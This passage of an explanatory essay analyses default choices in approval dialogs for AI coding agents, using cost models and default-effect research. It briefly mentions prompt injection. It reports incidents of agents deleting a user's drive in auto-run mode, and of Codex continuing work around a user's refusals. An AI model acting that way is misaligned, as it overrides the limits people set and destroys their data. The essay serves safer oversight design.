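# Safe defaults in approval dialogs

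## What an approval dialog is and where its defaults lie

An approval dialog is a prompt that holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. Computers have long used these prompts. For example, file managers show one before permanently deleting a file, and phones show one before letting an app read the phone's location. The same kind of prompt now controls AI agents' access to files, accounts and servers.

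In an approval dialog, one answer is usually easier to give than the others. The default is what happens if the person makes no deliberate choice, perhaps because they hit Enter while typing something else or have left the room. A default is safe if people can reverse its outcome or if it does no lasting harm. In most dialogs, that means refusing or waiting. A single dialog can have several defaults with different outcomes, so making it safe can take more than picking the right button.

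### A coding agent and a folder

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with other software to call and execute external tools. People often give an agent its goal in ordinary language. Its tools may include a memory, a computer interface and a web browser (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), and they let it plan and act with much less human help or oversight.

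A coding agent can edit files and run commands. Suppose a developer is short of disk space and tells a coding agent to clear out whatever a project no longer needs. The agent lists the project's files, finds a folder called `old-data` that no program in the project opens, and prepares the command `rm -r old-data`. On Linux and macOS, this command deletes the folder and its contents without moving them to the trash. Before the command runs, a dialog opens with the title "Delete the folder old-data?" Below the title, the dialog shows the command, a line explaining it, a menu that sets how long the permission lasts, and two buttons, Delete and Cancel.

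The layout broadly follows Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for designers of such dialogs. The situation is also common. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting AI models to tools, describes nearly the same case, in which a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent selects a deletion tool, and the program lists what it will delete before deleting anything.

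The command waits for approval because the agent may be wrong about the folder. No program opens `old-data`, but it may contain the only copy of last year's measurements. Ordinary software can make this sort of mistake too, but Michael and Roesner give reasons why agents are harder to keep within bounds: they do not behave the same way every time, they can take arbitrary actions, and they cannot cleanly separate instructions from data. Because of the last weakness, a sentence planted in a file or web page can steer an agent towards something its user never asked for, an attack known as prompt injection. Michael and Roesner also stress that the right permission depends on the user and the context. One developer might want `old-data` deleted while another needs it, and the agent's maker cannot write a rule in advance that distinguishes between them.

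### Five places where a default can sit

In the folder dialog, a default can be the button that Enter activates, the button that looks primary, the pre-selected permission scope, the permission mode, or the rule for what happens if nobody answers.

The default button is the one that Enter (Return on Apple keyboards) activates when a dialog opens. Microsoft's *Dialog controls*, a guide for Windows developers, describes a single property that sets it. The chosen button takes the accent colour. It also receives keyboard focus, so key presses go to it first, unless the dialog's content includes something else that can take focus. If the developer chooses no button, the dialog has no default, as in Microsoft's sample "Delete file permanently?" dialog. If Delete were the default in the folder dialog, a developer who was typing when it opened could lose the folder at the next press of Enter.

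A button's visual prominence is separate from whether it responds to Return, although toolkits such as Microsoft's tie the two together. An older edition of the guidelines for GNOME, a widely used Linux desktop, treated them as two settings. One button could respond to Return, and a button with an important affirmative role could have a highlighted "suggested" style. A designer can therefore let Return activate Cancel and still make Delete bright blue, but the safe keyboard default doesn't protect people who use a mouse or a touchscreen. Apple notes in an older copy of its interface guidelines that people sometimes choose a prominent button without reading it first. Such a click, though technically a choice rather than a default, is hardly more deliberate than a stray key press. Apple therefore tells developers not to give the primary role to a destructive button, even if it is the one people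 are most likely to want.

The scope of a permission is how far it reaches beyond the action on screen. Cloudscape's menu offers "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow", and whichever one the menu shows when the dialog opens is also a default. This default matters most to somebody who has read the dialog carefully. The developer may know that `old-data` is worthless and press Delete with good reason, but overlook that the menu was set to "Always allow", which in Cloudscape's scheme covers every later use of the same tool or command in all conversations. Other designs include the scope in the answers. One prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers four: yes, yes without asking again for commands of the same form, yes with a switch to a mode that prompts less, and no. How long a saved approval lasts in Claude Code also depends on what it covers. Approval for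 a command carries over to later sessions in the same code repository, but approval to modify files lapses when the session ends.

Some permissions are also hard to take back. When Michael and Roesner examined Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in mid-2026, they found no way inside the app to revoke a session's permission to delete files in a folder.

A permission mode decides which of an agent's actions prompt the user, so its default takes effect before any dialog appears. One mode in Claude Code accepts file edits automatically and generally runs `rm` commands on paths inside the project folder without a prompt. In that mode, the developer would never see the question about `old-data`. Most people do not pick a mode each time they start work, so the starting mode is also a default, and the vendor can change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports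 that in August 2026 the company began starting new sessions on several plans in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

Defaults also matter when a program decides whether a particular tool calls for a prompt. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's maker can label it as read-only or destructive, and the standard's default is to treat an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes. This cautious default works only as far as the program honours it, and the project acknowledges that programs differ in how strictly they do. If a deletion tool is falsely labelled read-only and the program trusts the label, it runs the tool without opening a dialog.

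Sometimes nobody answers the dialog, for example because the developer started the agent and went to lunch. The request can then wait indefinitely, or it can be refused or approved automatically after some time. Cloudscape advises cancelling the action and having the agent report that nothing ran. Security engineers would call this failing closed, meaning that the system blocks the action unless the user clearly approves it. Anthropic does much the same for deletions that Claude Code recognises as aimed at a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In two of the modes that prompt least, a terminal prompt for such a deletion becomes a denial after two minutes unless the user presses a key to stop the countdown. Dismissing a dialog is similar to not answering it. Microsoft's guide says developers should reserve the close button for a safe, nondestructive action, and pressing Escape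 or the system's back button has the same effect as that button.

Since designers set these five things separately, they can get some right and others wrong. Imagine that the team behind the folder dialog has thought hard about stray key presses and little about anything else:

| Where the default sits | How the team has set it | What follows without a deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Default button | Enter activates Cancel | The folder stays |
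| Button that looks primary | Delete is bright blue, Cancel is grey | A hasty click deletes the folder |
| Scope | The menu opens at "Always allow" | A yes meant for one folder covers later deletions |
| Permission mode | New sessions ask before every command | The dialog appears |
| No answer | The request expires as a refusal | The folder stays |

A reviewer who tested this dialog by pressing Enter, or by walking away from it, would find nothing wrong. But once the developer has pressed Delete with the menu set to "Always allow", the next deletion brings up no dialog, so the safe defaults for Enter and expiry no longer protect anything.

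### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and what can be undone

A person answering an approval dialog can wrongly approve an action that should have been stopped or wrongly refuse one that should have run. Pressing Delete is a wrong approval if `old-data` holds the only copy of the measurements. If it holds leftovers that anyone could regenerate, pressing Cancel is a wrong refusal that leaves the developer's disk full.

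Here a wrong refusal does little harm, because the folder is still there and the developer can change course a minute later. The developer may lose some time. According to Anthropic, a plain "No" at a prompt in Claude Code's main conversation ends the agent's turn, while a "No" with a comment lets the agent carry on with the comment as the reason. A wrong approval may destroy a year's measurements. Refusal isn't safe in itself, so the case for making Cancel the default rests entirely on this difference in what people can repair afterwards.

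Reversibility also separates destructive actions from others, though definitions differ. Apple's developer documentation applies *destructive* to buttons that delete user data or perform an irreversible operation. The Model Context Protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. That distinction suits files but works poorly for messages, because an email to the wrong customer is additive, yet the sender can't undo it once the customer has read it. A broader definition is more useful for approval dialogs, one that covers any action that deletes, overwrites, spends, sends or publishes in a way that is hard to undo.

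How hard an action is to undo depends less on the type of action than on whether there is a way to recover what it changed or removed. Moving `old-data` to the trash and running `rm -r old-data` are both deletions, but only the first leaves an easy way back. If the developer keeps a full copy elsewhere, even the second is only a nuisance. Two of Cloudscape's sample dialogs show a similar contrast at a larger scale. One confirms the release of new software to a live service, where the user can return to the old version for 24 hours. The other confirms the deletion of three database clusters together with their automated backups. The release sounds more dramatic but is much safer to approve, at least until the 24 hours are up, because the deletion removes both the data and the usual means of recovering it.

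Anthropic built the same idea into a 0-to-10 scale for grading the harm that agents do. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live service's production database scores 7. Leaking a company's entire source code, which no backup can undo, scores 10.

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) relates the account of a photographer in Greece who was building a photo-sorting program with Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents. The photographer had chosen a mode in which the agent runs commands without user input. A command meant to clear the project's cache ran on the root of the D: drive instead and wiped it, bypassing the Recycle Bin. The photographer could not recover the deleted files, but there were earlier copies of most of them on another drive.

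Suppose the backup to that other drive had needed approval and the dialog had expired unanswered. Under the usual rule, this would have been the cautious outcome, since nothing ran and nothing changed. But there would have been no backup, which was the one thing that later made the accident bearable.

Security updates raise the same difficulty. A person who clicks "Later" can install the update tomorrow, so the refusal looks reversible. But the flaw stays open in the meantime, and if an intruder copies the person's files tonight, installing the update tomorrow will not undo that. Designers judging whether a default is safe therefore have to consider what may happen while the action is on hold. Delaying the deletion of `old-data` does almost no harm, but delaying an urgent update or a backup may allow the harm that the action was meant to prevent.

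Both cases can occur in one task. If the developer tells the agent to copy `old-data` to a second drive and then delete the original, the agent may need approval for each step. Refusal by default suits the deletion but can do damage when applied to the copy. If the first dialog expires while the developer is away, the copy is never made. The developer may then return, assume the copy exists and approve the deletion, losing the measurements even though both dialogs defaulted to Cancel.

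## The argument that the default is the effective safety policy

A default takes effect only when nobody makes a deliberate choice, so its importance depends on how often that happens. Agentic AI Wiki's *Approval & Confirmation UX*, an unsigned playbook for designers of AI agents, assumes that it happens constantly. Under the heading "Defaults are the real policy", it argues that tired users choose whatever the dialog pre-selects, and that under load nobody reads. It gives no data for either claim, but the argument is easy to set out in steps:

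1. People answer some approval dialogs without reading them.
2. Those answers follow the default.
3. For those dialogs, therefore, whoever set the default has decided the outcome in advance.

Suppose a company's written policy is that a person must approve every deletion. If people press Enter on most of those dialogs without reading them, and Enter activates Delete, then most deletions go through and the written policy has little effect. This argument applies only to unread dialogs, and it doesn't settle which answer should be the default.

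The first premise, that people often don't read approval prompts carefully, is hard to dispute. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* likewise describes users who, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve. The survey is self-reported and counts people rather than prompts, so it can't be used to estimate what share of prompts go unread.

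The second premise is weaker. In this survey, "approved by default" describes a person's habit, not which button the dialog pre-selects. A person who approves everything is evidence for the first premise but a counterexample to the second.

### Roots in computer security and economics

The preference for refusal comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight design principles. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", says that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. One of their reasons was that designers of a large system will not think hard enough about some objects, and refusing access to those is safer. An unread dialog is similar because nobody has considered the request.

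Their other reason was that a faulty rule for granting access tends to fail by refusing people, who soon notice that they cannot get in, while a faulty rule for excluding people tends to fail by letting them in, which may go unnoticed. This reason applies less well to approval dialogs. An administrator who discovers a mistaken refusal can correct the rule once, but a developer who mistakenly refuses an agent's command hasn't corrected anything and may make the same mistake at the next dialog.

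Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, objects that the principle assumes a system built to give people information. In such a system, a refusal leaves the user with whatever information they already had. When software controls physical things, a refusal can leave the user unable to stop something dangerous. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to take back control from anti-stall software acting on faulty sensor data.

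In the economics paper *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) pointed out that somebody often has to choose a default. An employer with a retirement plan must decide what happens to new employees who never return the form, and neither enrolling them nor leaving them out is neutral. Thaler and Sunstein argued that requiring everyone to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because it is another option with its own drawbacks, and many employees would rather not have to choose. A dialog with no default button likewise needs a rule for when nobody answers.

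Thaler and Sunstein recommend choosing a default by cost-benefit analysis where possible. Where it isn't, one alternative they suggest is to pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. These two methods can lead to different defaults for coding agents. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, so pre-selecting Approve would probably produce the fewest opt-outs. But it could still be the worse default if the few wrong approvals did enough harm. Thaler and Sunstein also warn that people's choices may depend on the default, in which case counting those choices cannot determine which default to use.

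Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, turned the comparison of costs into a mathematical model of retirement saving. In the model, each employee has an ideal savings rate but starts at the default. Leaving the default takes effort, and the amount of effort varies from one period to the next. Staying has a cost too, which grows with the square of the distance between the default and the employee's ideal. Employees may also procrastinate. A planner who cannot see individual ideals looks for the default that minimises the total expected loss, and when employees procrastinate the answer is always one of three:

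- a default in the middle of the range, if people's ideals are fairly similar
- an "offset" default towards one end, which is bad enough for some people that they leave at once, while others can stay near their ideal until a convenient moment
- an active decision, with no default, if people's ideals differ widely and they have a strong tendency to procrastinate

The model's method of comparing defaults by the losses they lead to, including the losses of people who never choose, is more useful here than its conclusions. Pre-selecting Deny when most requests are harmless is a little like an offset default, since it is the wrong answer for most requests and is supposed to provoke a quick response. But the results for retirement saving depend on procrastination, and a person facing an approval dialog is more likely to hurry. The model also assumes that employees know their own ideal savings rate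 better than the planner does, whereas a developer who hasn't read a command doesn't know whether it should run.

A choice that is meant to be active can still have a default. The company that Carroll and colleagues studied required new employees to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. It treated the 5% who did not hand it in as having declined, though it never publicised this rule.

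### What changing the default saves

The same kind of comparison works for an approval dialog with two answers, Approve and Deny. It needs six quantities:

- p, the share of requests that ought to be refused
- q, the share of prompts that people answer without reading
- aA, the share of unread prompts that people approve when Approve is pre-selected
- aD, the share of unread prompts that people approve when Deny is pre-selected
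- H, the average cost of a wrong approval
- C, the average cost of a wrong refusal

Start with Approve pre-selected. A share qp of all prompts are both unread and harmful. People approve a fraction aA of these, at a cost of H each. Another share, q(1 − p), are unread and harmless, and people refuse a fraction 1 − aA of these, at a cost of C each. The expected cost per prompt from unread answers is therefore

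q[aA pH + (1 − aA)(1 − p)C]

With Deny pre-selected, aD takes the place of aA:

q[aD pH + (1 − aD)(1 − p)C]

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the saving per prompt from moving the default from Approve to Deny:

**q(aA − aD)[pH − (1 − p)C]**

People who read the prompt do not appear in the result because the derivation assumes that they answer the same way under either default.

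In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, let p = 0.01, q = 0.8, aA = 0.95 and aD = 0.35. Ten of the requests are harmful, and people answer eight of those without reading, along with 792 of the 990 harmless ones.

| Unread answers per 1,000 prompts | Approve pre-selected | Deny pre-selected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 fewer |
| Wrong refusals | 39.6 | 514.8 | 475.2 more |

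Deny is the better default only if preventing 4.8 wrong approvals outweighs causing 475.2 wrong refusals, so H must be more than 99 times C. The 99 is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, (1 − p)/p. The threshold would be 9 if one request in ten were harmful, and 999 if one in a thousand were.

If each wrong refusal wastes one minute of a developer's time, the Deny default adds almost eight hours of lost work per 1,000 prompts. It saves time overall if the average wrong approval takes more than 99 minutes to put right. The time needed ranges from far less than that for an overwritten scratch file to far more for the loss of a year's measurements. H has to be an average over all wrong approvals, including the many that may do little damage, so it makes sense to work out the answer separately for different kinds of request. A command that deletes a folder with no backup may call for a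 Deny default even if a request to read a file in the same project does not.

Inattention changes the size of the gain but not its sign. If people left only 40% of prompts unread, the Deny default would prevent 2.4 wrong approvals and add 237.6 wrong refusals, and the threshold would still be 99. Inattention makes the choice of default more important, but whether Deny is the better choice depends on p, H and C, so the argument "Nobody reads these dialogs, so Deny should be the default" is incomplete.

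The difference aA − aD is the share of unread answers that the default changes. It also affects only the size, provided Deny lowers the approval rate. In the example, out of every 100 unread prompts, people approve 35 and refuse 5 whatever the dialog pre-selects, assuming nobody deliberately goes against the default. The other 60 follow the default. Since 80% of prompts go unread, the default decides 480 of the 1,000 prompts, which is a large share but less than half.

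*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) reaches the same kind of result for legal defaults. In its example, 60% of people lose 10 from a more protective arrangement and 40% gain 20. Although most people lose, the average value of the protection is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so protection is the better default if people don't know which group they belong to. This is the bracket in the formula above with p = 0.4, H = 20 and C = 10. If everybody knows their group, the less protective default is slightly better because fewer people have to opt out.

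The trouble of opting out is also the only drawback of a safe default that the Agentic AI Wiki playbook mentions. It describes this as an extra click on the common path. In the worked example, pre-selecting Deny makes people override the default 436 more times per 1,000 prompts, assuming that those who read the prompts always answer correctly. At one second each, these overrides take about seven minutes. The 475 wrong refusals are a much larger drawback, but the playbook doesn't mention them.

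### Selective reading and influenced readers

The formula assumes that people are as likely to leave a harmful request unread as a harmless one, but people choose what to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Suppose people leave 80% of harmless requests unread but only 40% of harmful ones. Pre-selecting Deny then prevents 2.4 wrong approvals instead of 4.8 and still adds 475 wrong refusals, so H has to be 198 times C for the default to break even. The formula should therefore use the share of harmful requests among unread prompts as p, which may be much lower than the share among all prompts.

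A quick glance can have the opposite effect. A developer might click Approve for a familiar test command but accept the Deny default for anything unfamiliar. If the default changed the answer for only 30% of unread harmless requests but still changed it for 60% of unread harmful ones, the number of wrong refusals it added would fall to about 238 and the threshold to about 50.

Approval prompts differ in how much they reveal at a glance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some agents show little more than "Allow this action?", so users have to guess what they are approving, while others show the raw command, which mostly helps technical users. Even the command may not reveal much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine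 but runs whatever code the script contains.

The formula also assumes that the default has no effect on people who read the prompt, but evidence from retirement saving gives some reason to doubt this. Carroll and colleagues cite a company that began enrolling some employees automatically. Employees who were not automatically enrolled then moved their own investments towards the default fund, apparently taking it as advice. Their savings rates did not shift in the same way, perhaps because they knew better how much they wanted to save. A developer who reads a command but cannot judge it is more like the employees choosing a fund, and might take a pre-selected Approve as a sign that the command is safe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on ways of supervising agents, avoided giving such advice by describing each action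 without recommending approval. If the default does influence readers, it affects more prompts than the formula allows for.

The default may change how many people read. In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's example, finding out which group you belong to is worth 6.6 if the less protective arrangement is the default and 5.4 if the protective one is, with the other numbers unchanged. If finding out costs 6, people do it only under the less protective default.

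A Deny default in an approval dialog might make developers look at the command, or it might only make them look for the other button. If it reduced the share of unread prompts from 80% to 60%, and the additional readers all answered correctly, it would prevent 5.5 wrong approvals per 1,000 prompts and add 346.5 wrong refusals. The threshold would fall from 99 to 63. A difference in attention between the two defaults can therefore change which one is better, even though the level of inattention alone cannot.

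### Users who click whatever lets the work continue

The main objection to the argument is that many inattentive people want the agent to carry on, know which button lets it do so, and click that button whichever button is the default. For such users, aD rises to equal aA, so the default stops mattering. The respondents who told Salerno and colleagues that they approve by default seem to fit this description, and so does an interviewee who complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

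Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call a default "slippery" when people opt out of it without learning enough to know whether they should. They expect this when opting out is easy but becoming informed takes much more effort, so people go by a general impression of which option is better. An approval dialog fits this description closely, because overriding Deny takes one click, while working out what a command will do may take several minutes. A developer who believes that the agent is nearly always right will approve without reading and, on the illustrative numbers, will be right 99 times in 100.

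In 2010 the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging a fee to cover overdrafts on card purchases unless the customer opted in. Regulators were most worried about people who overdrew often, yet 45% of that group opted in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) identifies four conditions that make protective defaults fail in this way: a firm has a motive to oppose the default, the firm has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and the customer has no settled preference. Willis's summary of the article, published on Credit Slips under the same title (2013), adds that banks made staying with the default more burdensome than leaving it.

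Refusing a coding agent's requests can also be the more burdensome choice, even though the agent has no overdraft fees to collect. Salerno and colleagues note that agents typically look for another way to complete the task after a refusal. That can lead to more dialogs, whereas one approval is usually enough. The user also has a motive to depart from the default, because they gave the agent the task and want it finished.

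If these habits raised aD from 0.35 to 0.90 in the worked example, pre-selecting Deny would prevent only 0.4 wrong approvals per 1,000 prompts and add about 40 wrong refusals. H would still need to be 99 times C for Deny to be the better default. The habits therefore give no reason to pre-select Approve, but they would remove most of the protection that Deny was supposed to provide. The effective policy would then be the users' habit of approving, and designers could influence the result more by changing which actions open a dialog than by choosing the default.

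The objection does not apply when the person makes no choice, such as when they press Enter by accident or leave a request unanswered. The second premise is true by definition in those cases, but it is much more doubtful for people who are at the keyboard, in a hurry, and want the agent to continue.

### Refusals that the user notices and retries

The time lost to a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. If the agent reports that it could not run the command, the developer can ask again and approve the second request. If this took ten seconds, the Deny default would waste about 80 minutes per 1,000 prompts instead of almost eight hours, and it would be worthwhile if the average wrong approval set the developer back more than 16.5 minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people soon notice a refusal therefore supports Deny.

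Retrying may also teach people to stop paying attention. A developer who repeatedly has to retry harmless requests learns to see the first refusal as a nuisance and to click Approve. As this happens, aD moves towards aA. Quick retries therefore make the Deny default less inconvenient at first but may make it less effective later.

Retries can bring back harmful requests as well. In the worked example, pre-selecting Deny leads the developer to refuse 5.2 of the eight unread harmful requests. If the agent proposes them again and the developer approves each one the second time without reading it, all 5.2 go ahead and the default has only delayed them. The retry improves safety if it gets the developer to read the command the second time.

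A refusal may do much more harm than a few seconds' delay if the user doesn't notice it or can't follow its consequences. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals and could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

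People who tire of refusals and repeated prompts can also turn the dialogs off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In the worked example, users with no dialogs would let through all ten harmful requests per 1,000, compared with 7.6 under an Approve default and 2.8 under a Deny default. A Deny default would let through as many harmful requests as an Approve default if it drove two-thirds of users to switch off dialogs they would otherwise have kept.

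## How much a pre-selected option changes choices, and why

The saving from a Deny default depends partly on aA − aD, the share of unread answers that change when the dialog pre-selects Deny instead of Approve. The 60% used in the worked example was picked for illustration. Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have measured something close to this, called the default effect, which is the rise in an option's share of choices caused by making it the default. Their experiments mostly involve organ donation, insurance, savings and shopping, so we can't take the number for an approval dialog from them, but they do give an idea of how large the effect tends to be, how much it varies, and why people stay with an option somebody else picked.

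### The average effect and the spread around it

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools 58 results from multiple studies, with 73,675 participants in total. Each result compares an opt-out question, where people get the option unless they decline it, with an opt-in question, where they get it only if they ask. Comparing a dialog that pre-selects Approve with one that pre-selects Deny would have the same design. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

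Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. Suppose one group gets a donation form with a high amount pre-selected, and another gets the same form with a low amount pre-selected. If the donations in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.68 means that the average member of the first group gives more than about 75% of the people in the second group do. If the default had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

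For yes-or-no choices there is no amount to average, so Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages into d with an arcsine transformation. In its usual form, this is

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ is the share of people who end up with the option under opt-out and p₂ the share under opt-in. A rise from one third to two thirds gives a d of 0.68. The same d covers fewer percentage points when most people already agree: starting from 80%, it takes the share to about 98%. Across the 38 results that came from yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

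The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, and individual results vary far more widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Very large studies raise this percentage, but it was still about 93% without the results that had more than 1,000 participants. One trial with customers of a German energy supplier accounts for 41,952 of the participants, so the total number of participants makes the evidence look broader than it is.

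Jachimowicz and colleagues then tried to explain the variation. Defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying products and services, and probably smaller ones on environmental decisions. Effects did not detectably differ between laboratory and field studies, between online and offline studies, or between studies with and without real money at stake. Even with all these features in the model, more than 90% of the variation remained unexplained. A designer who moves the default from Approve to Deny therefore can't count on a shift of 27 points, or even on a shift in the right direction.

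### Organ donation and its replication

The best-known case is organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Two versions of the question had a default, which people could change with one mouse click. When the default was to be a donor, 82% stayed donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% signed up. In a third version with no default, 79% chose to donate.

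The third group's answers were close to those under the opt-out default, so most of the 40-point gap came from willing people not opting in under the opt-in default. If the same pattern held for approval dialogs, where most users want to approve, pre-selecting Approve would change choices little compared with having no default button, while pre-selecting Deny would change them a lot.

In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 people, after publicly registering their plans before collecting data. The effect appeared again but was much smaller. Under the opt-out default, 73.5% agreed to donate, compared with 62.5% under opt-in and 69.7% with no default. The gap between opt-out and opt-in, measured as d, fell from about 0.86 in the original experiment to about 0.24.

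Chandrashekar and colleagues also told some participants that their consent would lapse after three years. This made no detectable difference. Of those participants, 70.3% agreed, compared with 65.8% of those who were told nothing about a time limit. The result gives no sign that people become more careful when they learn that a choice is permanent. The comparison with approval dialogs is loose, though, because an organ donor can normally change the decision at any time before death, while a deleted folder may be lost immediately.

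Defaults can also change recorded consent much more than they change the number of organ donations. Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries and found that the share of people counted as willing donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumes consent. They estimated a much smaller rise in actual donations, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Families can object, and hospitals need staff and equipment. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and urges governments to invest in the health services that procure and transplant organs. Approval dialogs usually have no such intermediate steps, so a default that changes a developer's answer also changes whether a command such as `rm -r old-data` runs.

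### Publication bias

The shrinking effect raises the question of whether the average of 0.68 is too high, as it would be if researchers and journals published striking results but not weak ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that plots each effect's size against its precision and estimates which results are missing, assuming that the full set would be symmetrical. It suggested that eight results were missing, all with large effects, and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. A second test found no significant asymmetry, but Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution because that test can mislead when effects vary as much as these do.

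Evidence from outside the meta-analysis mostly points the other way. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite work by DellaVigna and Linos, who compared published studies of nudges with trials run by government "nudge units" in the United States and found larger effects in the published studies. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option, and defaults are one kind. The same worry led to a public dispute in 2022, after Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of nudge and reported a moderate average effect. Maier and colleagues replied that no evidence for an effect remained after adjusting for publication bias.

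That dispute concerned nudges of all kinds, including reminders and information labels, so it doesn't settle how strong defaults are. The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues is more useful here because they registered it in advance, which left little room for selective reporting. Its results support a real effect, but one well below the published average, at least for one hypothetical question on a screen.

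The earlier example had 1,000 prompts, ten of which should be refused, and assumed that the default decides 48% of all answers. The table replaces that 48% with the two measured figures and assumes that the default changes the answers to the same share of harmful and harmless requests.

| Source of the figure | Share of all answers the default changes | Wrong approvals a Deny default prevents | Wrong refusals it adds |
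|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 48% | 4.8 | 475 |
| Average of yes-or-no choices in Jachimowicz and colleagues | 27% | 2.7 | 267 |
| Organ donation in Chandrashekar and colleagues | 11% | 1.1 | 109 |

The break-even ratio is 99 in every row, but the amount at stake falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last. If the true figure is near 11%, choosing the right default still makes sense, but eight or nine of the ten harmful requests will get the same answer whichever option is pre-selected.

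### When the wording matters more than the default

Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a second experiment, from 2002, and this time found no default effect. People who had answered some health questions could agree to hear about further surveys, and 60.5% agreed under the opt-out default, compared with 61.1% under the opt-in default.

The wording of the question, on the other hand, had a large effect. When it read "Notify me about more health surveys", 91.7% agreed to be notified. When it read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", only 28.9% did, and about 71% answered "Yes" to not being notified. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay, so most of them probably did want more surveys. Many probably answered "Yes" without noticing the "NOT".

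An approval dialog can cause the same mistake. If the folder dialog asked "Cancel the deletion?" above buttons marked Yes and No, a developer who wanted to keep `old-data` might click No. A safe default doesn't prevent this, because the developer chooses a button deliberately but misunderstands what it does. Buttons marked Delete and Cancel avoid the problem.

### Saving effort

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with defaults: doing so saves effort, the default looks like a recommendation, and people treat the default as something they already have. The reasons matter to designers because each predicts different behaviour in an approval dialog.

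A default can save people the effort of acting and of working out which option is better. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, studied both in a field experiment in Afghanistan, where they randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching incentive did. They concluded from further experiments that most of the effect came from the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and from present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens.

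Other studies found less evidence that people keep defaults to save effort. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) timed people's decisions in an experiment on choosing light bulbs. If people accept defaults to avoid thinking, those who decide quickly should accept them more often. The faster half kept the default 56.9% of the time and the slower half 62.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how hard it was to leave the default in each study, and these scores didn't predict the size of the effect either. But they point out that few of the studies varied the effort much. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile, for instance, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

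In an approval dialog, clicking Approve takes hardly more or less effort than clicking Deny. The remaining effort is mental: the developer has to work out whether a command is safe, and can avoid doing so by always clicking Approve just as well as by accepting the default. The effort explanation therefore gives a strong reason to expect that people won't read the dialogs, but only a weak reason to expect that they will leave a pre-selected Deny in place.

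### Reading the default as a recommendation

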